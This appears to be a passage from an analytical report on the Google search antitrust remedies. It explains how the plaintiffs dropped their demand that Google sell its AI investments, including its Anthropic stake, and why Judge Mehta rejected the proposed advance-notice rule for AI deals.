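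No public document shows that Anthropic's filing caused the withdrawal, and the plaintiffs did not mention Anthropic when they explained their decision. Anthropic had objected three weeks before the withdrawal, and its warning that a sale would damage competition resembles the reason the plaintiffs gave. But they had opposed Anthropic's sworn declaration only a week before withdrawing the demand, so it would have been odd for them to rely on it.

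According to Godoy (2025), in *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case*, Google argued after Donald Trump's re-election that the plaintiffs' approach would weaken the company in AI and endanger American technological leadership. It also argued that national security required it to keep its AI investments. These arguments may have persuaded the department on AI, but the plaintiffs still wanted Google to sell Chrome. A Google spokesperson repeated the company's November complaint about the scope of the proposals.

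### The change of administration

Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, between the two proposals. Mintz emphasised this change, calling the withdrawal the "first concrete sign of a divergence" between the two administrations on AI and linking it to Trump's preference for light regulation of the technology. The timing fits that explanation, as does the plaintiffs' decision to drop a demand about AI while keeping most of the others. But Mintz cited no one inside the department.

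The rest of the filing does not suggest that the new administration was going easy on Google. The plaintiffs kept the Chrome sale and the ban on paying for default placement, and they still wanted a sale of Android if the other measures failed. They called Google an "economic goliath". Trump's first administration had brought the case in 2020, and Godoy reported that Trump had said the crackdown on large technology companies would continue. State attorneys general from both parties, who were independent of the Trump administration, also signed the revised proposal.

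The plaintiffs also softened some demands that had little to do with AI investments. They let Google pay Apple for things unrelated to search and no longer insisted that Google immediately supply search ads to competitors at cost. Mehta had complained in January that parts of the November 2024 proposal lacked detail, and the plaintiffs were preparing to defend every item at a hearing. The demand that Google sell its AI investments was an obvious one to drop because it had so little to do with the violation.

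These explanations are compatible. New leaders may have been more willing to accept evidence against the sale, and the lawyers may have been glad to drop a demand that was hard to defend. The public documents do not show which mattered most.

### How the notice rule would have worked

The notice rule was in paragraphs IV.H and IV.I of the March 2025 proposal. It covered companies that competed with Google in search or search text advertising, and any company that controlled a generative AI product or a "Search Access Point", such as a browser. It covered Anthropic because of Claude.

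According to the September 2025 opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google would have had to report a plan to acquire "any interest" in such a company. The same duty applied to starting or expanding a joint venture, partnership or collaboration. The procedure had three steps:

1. Google would notify the plaintiffs at least 30 days before completing the deal, giving the information that a federal merger filing requires.
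2. The plaintiffs could ask for more information.
3. If they did, Google would have to wait another 30 days after supplying everything they had requested.

The notice rule was much milder than the consent requirement in the November 2024 proposal. It would have given the plaintiffs time to examine a deal and, if they objected, to ask a court to stop it.

The rule was still very broad. It set no minimum value, so Google would have had to report a $50,000 investment in a start-up with a chatbot. An expansion of Anthropic's computing contracts might have counted as a larger "collaboration", even if Google bought no shares.

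### What merger law already required

American companies already report large acquisitions under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 and must then wait before completing them. In 2025 the reporting threshold was $126.4 million. The notice rule exempted any deal that Google had to report under the Act.

At the closing argument, the lawyer for the plaintiffs said the plaintiffs wanted the Act's approach without its thresholds, and Mehta took the rule to require reporting of smaller deals. For Anthropic, however, the type of share mattered more than the size of the deal. The Act covers purchases of voting securities, which federal regulations define as securities that let their owner vote for directors, either now or after conversion. A buyer of non-voting shares therefore has nothing to report, even if the shares cost billions.

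An investor can also buy a convertible note without reporting the purchase, but may have to file before converting it into voting shares. Google's Anthropic notes could convert only into non-voting shares, so Google would not have had to file when buying or converting them.

The notice rule would have closed this gap by covering "any interest". Without the rule, the Justice Department could still investigate an investment in Anthropic, but it would have to learn of the deal some other way.

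### Google's $750 million note

The note Google was due to buy from Anthropic in September 2025 shows how much the three proposals differed. None of them was in force that month, so the comparison assumes each had already taken effect.

| Order | Google's existing 14% stake | The $750 million note |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 proposal | Google must sell within six months | Google needs the government's written consent |
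| March 2025 proposal | Google keeps it | Google must give notice and wait |
| December 2025 judgment | Google keeps it | Google can buy it without giving notice |

The November 2024 proposal would have required Google to sell the note along with its shares, because the note was an interest in an AI company. Google might have argued that the note was not a new investment, since the two companies had agreed to it in 2023, but that argument would have helped only briefly.

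Under the March 2025 proposal, Google would have had to give notice by 31 August to complete the purchase on 30 September. If the plaintiffs had asked for more information on the last day and Google had taken 45 days to supply it, Google would have answered on 14 November and could have completed the purchase on 14 December, about two and a half months late.

Google could have avoided that delay by giving notice in the spring, since it had known about the purchase for two years. A new funding round would have been harder to plan for, because start-ups often raise money quickly and a founder choosing between Google and another investor might not wait for a government review.

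The judgment Mehta actually entered did not require Google to report the note. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act did not require it either, even though the note was nearly six times the size of the smallest deal reportable under the act.

### Anthropic's case against the rule

Anthropic and two technology industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet, filed their brief on 9 May 2025, the last day of the evidence hearing. *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* (Godoy, 2025) reports their argument that the notice rule would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies and would probably stop it from doing so. Without Google's investments and partnerships, they wrote, the largest technology companies, "including Google itself", would dominate advanced AI, and application developers and users would have fewer alternatives.

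This was much the same argument that Anthropic had made against the forced sale, but it was weaker here because the notice rule would have let Google keep its shares and buy more. Google was used to merger filings, and a one-month wait would hardly have deterred it from a large investment it expected to be profitable.

Anthropic's argument was stronger for small deals. Preparing a merger-style filing could cost a lot relative to a $1 million investment. Google might also have hesitated to send details of its AI plans to the government lawyers who were suing it. These concerns could have led Google to skip some investments, but they do not make it likely that Google would have stopped investing in AI companies altogether.

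### The plaintiffs' defence

The plaintiffs replied to such objections on 29 May, the day before closing arguments, in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). They argued that the rule would not burden the AI industry because other investors were funding it generously, and quoted the testimony of Google's economic expert, Lorin Hitt, that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI". They added that AI companies also needed data, skilled staff and computing power, and could get all of these from many suppliers.

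The argument that AI companies could easily find money elsewhere was a good answer to Anthropic's claim that a few giants would dominate if Google invested less. But it also weakened the case for the rule, because companies with other sources of money would have less reason to avoid competing with Google for fear of losing its support.

In the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), the plaintiffs explained why they had singled out Google. Google was building generative AI into its search and advertising products, and their expert Greg Durrett had testified that its advantages in search could help it build better AI models. They added that Google could keep investing, under duties similar to those in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

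The plaintiffs' evidence concerned Google's own AI products. In defending the rule, they cited no instance of Google using an investment to hold back another AI company. The lack of such an example had been the main weakness of their original argument, and the documents and testimony they had gathered since November did not supply one.

The plaintiffs also described the rule, like the original demand, as a safeguard against evasion. Early notice would let them step in before a deal weakened the judgment. This was their best argument, since it is easier to stop a deal than to undo one. Their lawyer added in closing arguments that notices would help them understand a changing market. That would be useful to a regulator, but it would do little to repair the harm Google had done in search.

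### Why Mehta refused the rule

Mehta refused the notice rule on 2 September 2025, in about two pages of a 230-page opinion. He wrote that the rule did not fit Google's unlawful conduct, because he had not found that Google made any anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture.

Mehta relied on the 2002 remedies decision in the Microsoft case. The plaintiffs in that case wanted Microsoft to report investments in fields as varied as computer manufacturing, cable television and insurance. The judge refused, calling the idea "so far removed from any liability in this case" that she could not see how it served the purposes of a remedy. Mehta acknowledged that the Microsoft proposal was much broader than the notice rule but thought the same criticism applied.

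Mehta also cited *Zenith Radio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that the plaintiffs had quoted in March. It allows a judge to prohibit acts of the same type or class as the proven violation, but not to restrain unrelated future violations. He thought the notice rule would do the latter.

Mehta was willing to extend remedies to AI, so the subject itself was not the obstacle to the demand. He wrote that the remedies phase had been as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition between search engines. He barred exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Google Search, because Google could use the same kind of contract for a new product. Buying shares in Anthropic was a different kind of act from signing exclusive contracts.

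Mehta refused the rule on this ground, so he did not have to decide whether it would have discouraged investment. He cited the May 2025 brief in his findings about the AI industry as evidence that Google had invested in Anthropic, but he did not mention the brief's arguments when he explained why he refused the rule.

The judge's reasoning suggests that the original demand would have failed too. He refused to order the sale of Chrome and said the plaintiffs had "overreached", since Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. Google had not used its Anthropic shares for that purpose either. He considered advance notice too remote from the violation, and he would probably have said the same of a forced sale.

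### A "highly competitive" industry

Mehta also found that the generative AI industry was "highly competitive". He pointed to new entrants such as DeepSeek and Grok, how often one company's model overtook another's, and the large sums that AI companies could raise. OpenAI, for example, had recently raised $40 billion.

The market shares suggest less competition. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Much of the testimony about competition also came from Google's employees and its paid expert, although a witness from OpenAI agreed with them. The finding is more convincing about how fast the industry was changing than about how evenly companies shared its customers.

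In the dispute about Anthropic, the finding supported both the plaintiffs' view that AI companies could manage without Google's money and Google's view that AI needed no special protection from the company. Mehta did not cite the finding as a reason for refusing the notice rule.

### The judgment and the appeals

Mehta entered the *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) on 5 December. Its prohibitions concern distribution contracts and do not restrict Google's investments, but some of them could help Anthropic. For instance, Google may not pay a phone maker on condition that it keeps other companies' AI products off its phones. Any agreement that makes Google Search or a Google AI product the default must end after a year. Competitors that qualify for Google's search data may also use it in their own AI products.

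Google appealed the finding that it broke the law and the orders to share data and supply search results to competitors. It also objected to letting AI companies benefit from those orders. The plaintiffs, who had won the main judgment, filed their own appeals, known as cross-appeals.

In the *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, filed on 21 October 2026, the US Department of Justice and the states in its suit challenged only Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. They did not ask the appeals court to revive the notice rule or order Google to sell its AI investments. The brief was not filed on behalf of the separate group of states led by Colorado. It lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple among the companies that filed amicus briefs in the appeal, but not Anthropic. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the department filed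 the brief.

Mehta allowed Google to continue the payments largely because a ban would have hurt phone makers, browser developers and others that depended on them. The department argues that he should first have asked whether a ban was necessary to restore competition in search, and that harm to other businesses matters only when a judge is choosing between remedies that would work. If the appeals court agrees, third parties will find it harder to defeat a remedy by arguing, as Anthropic did, that it would harm them.
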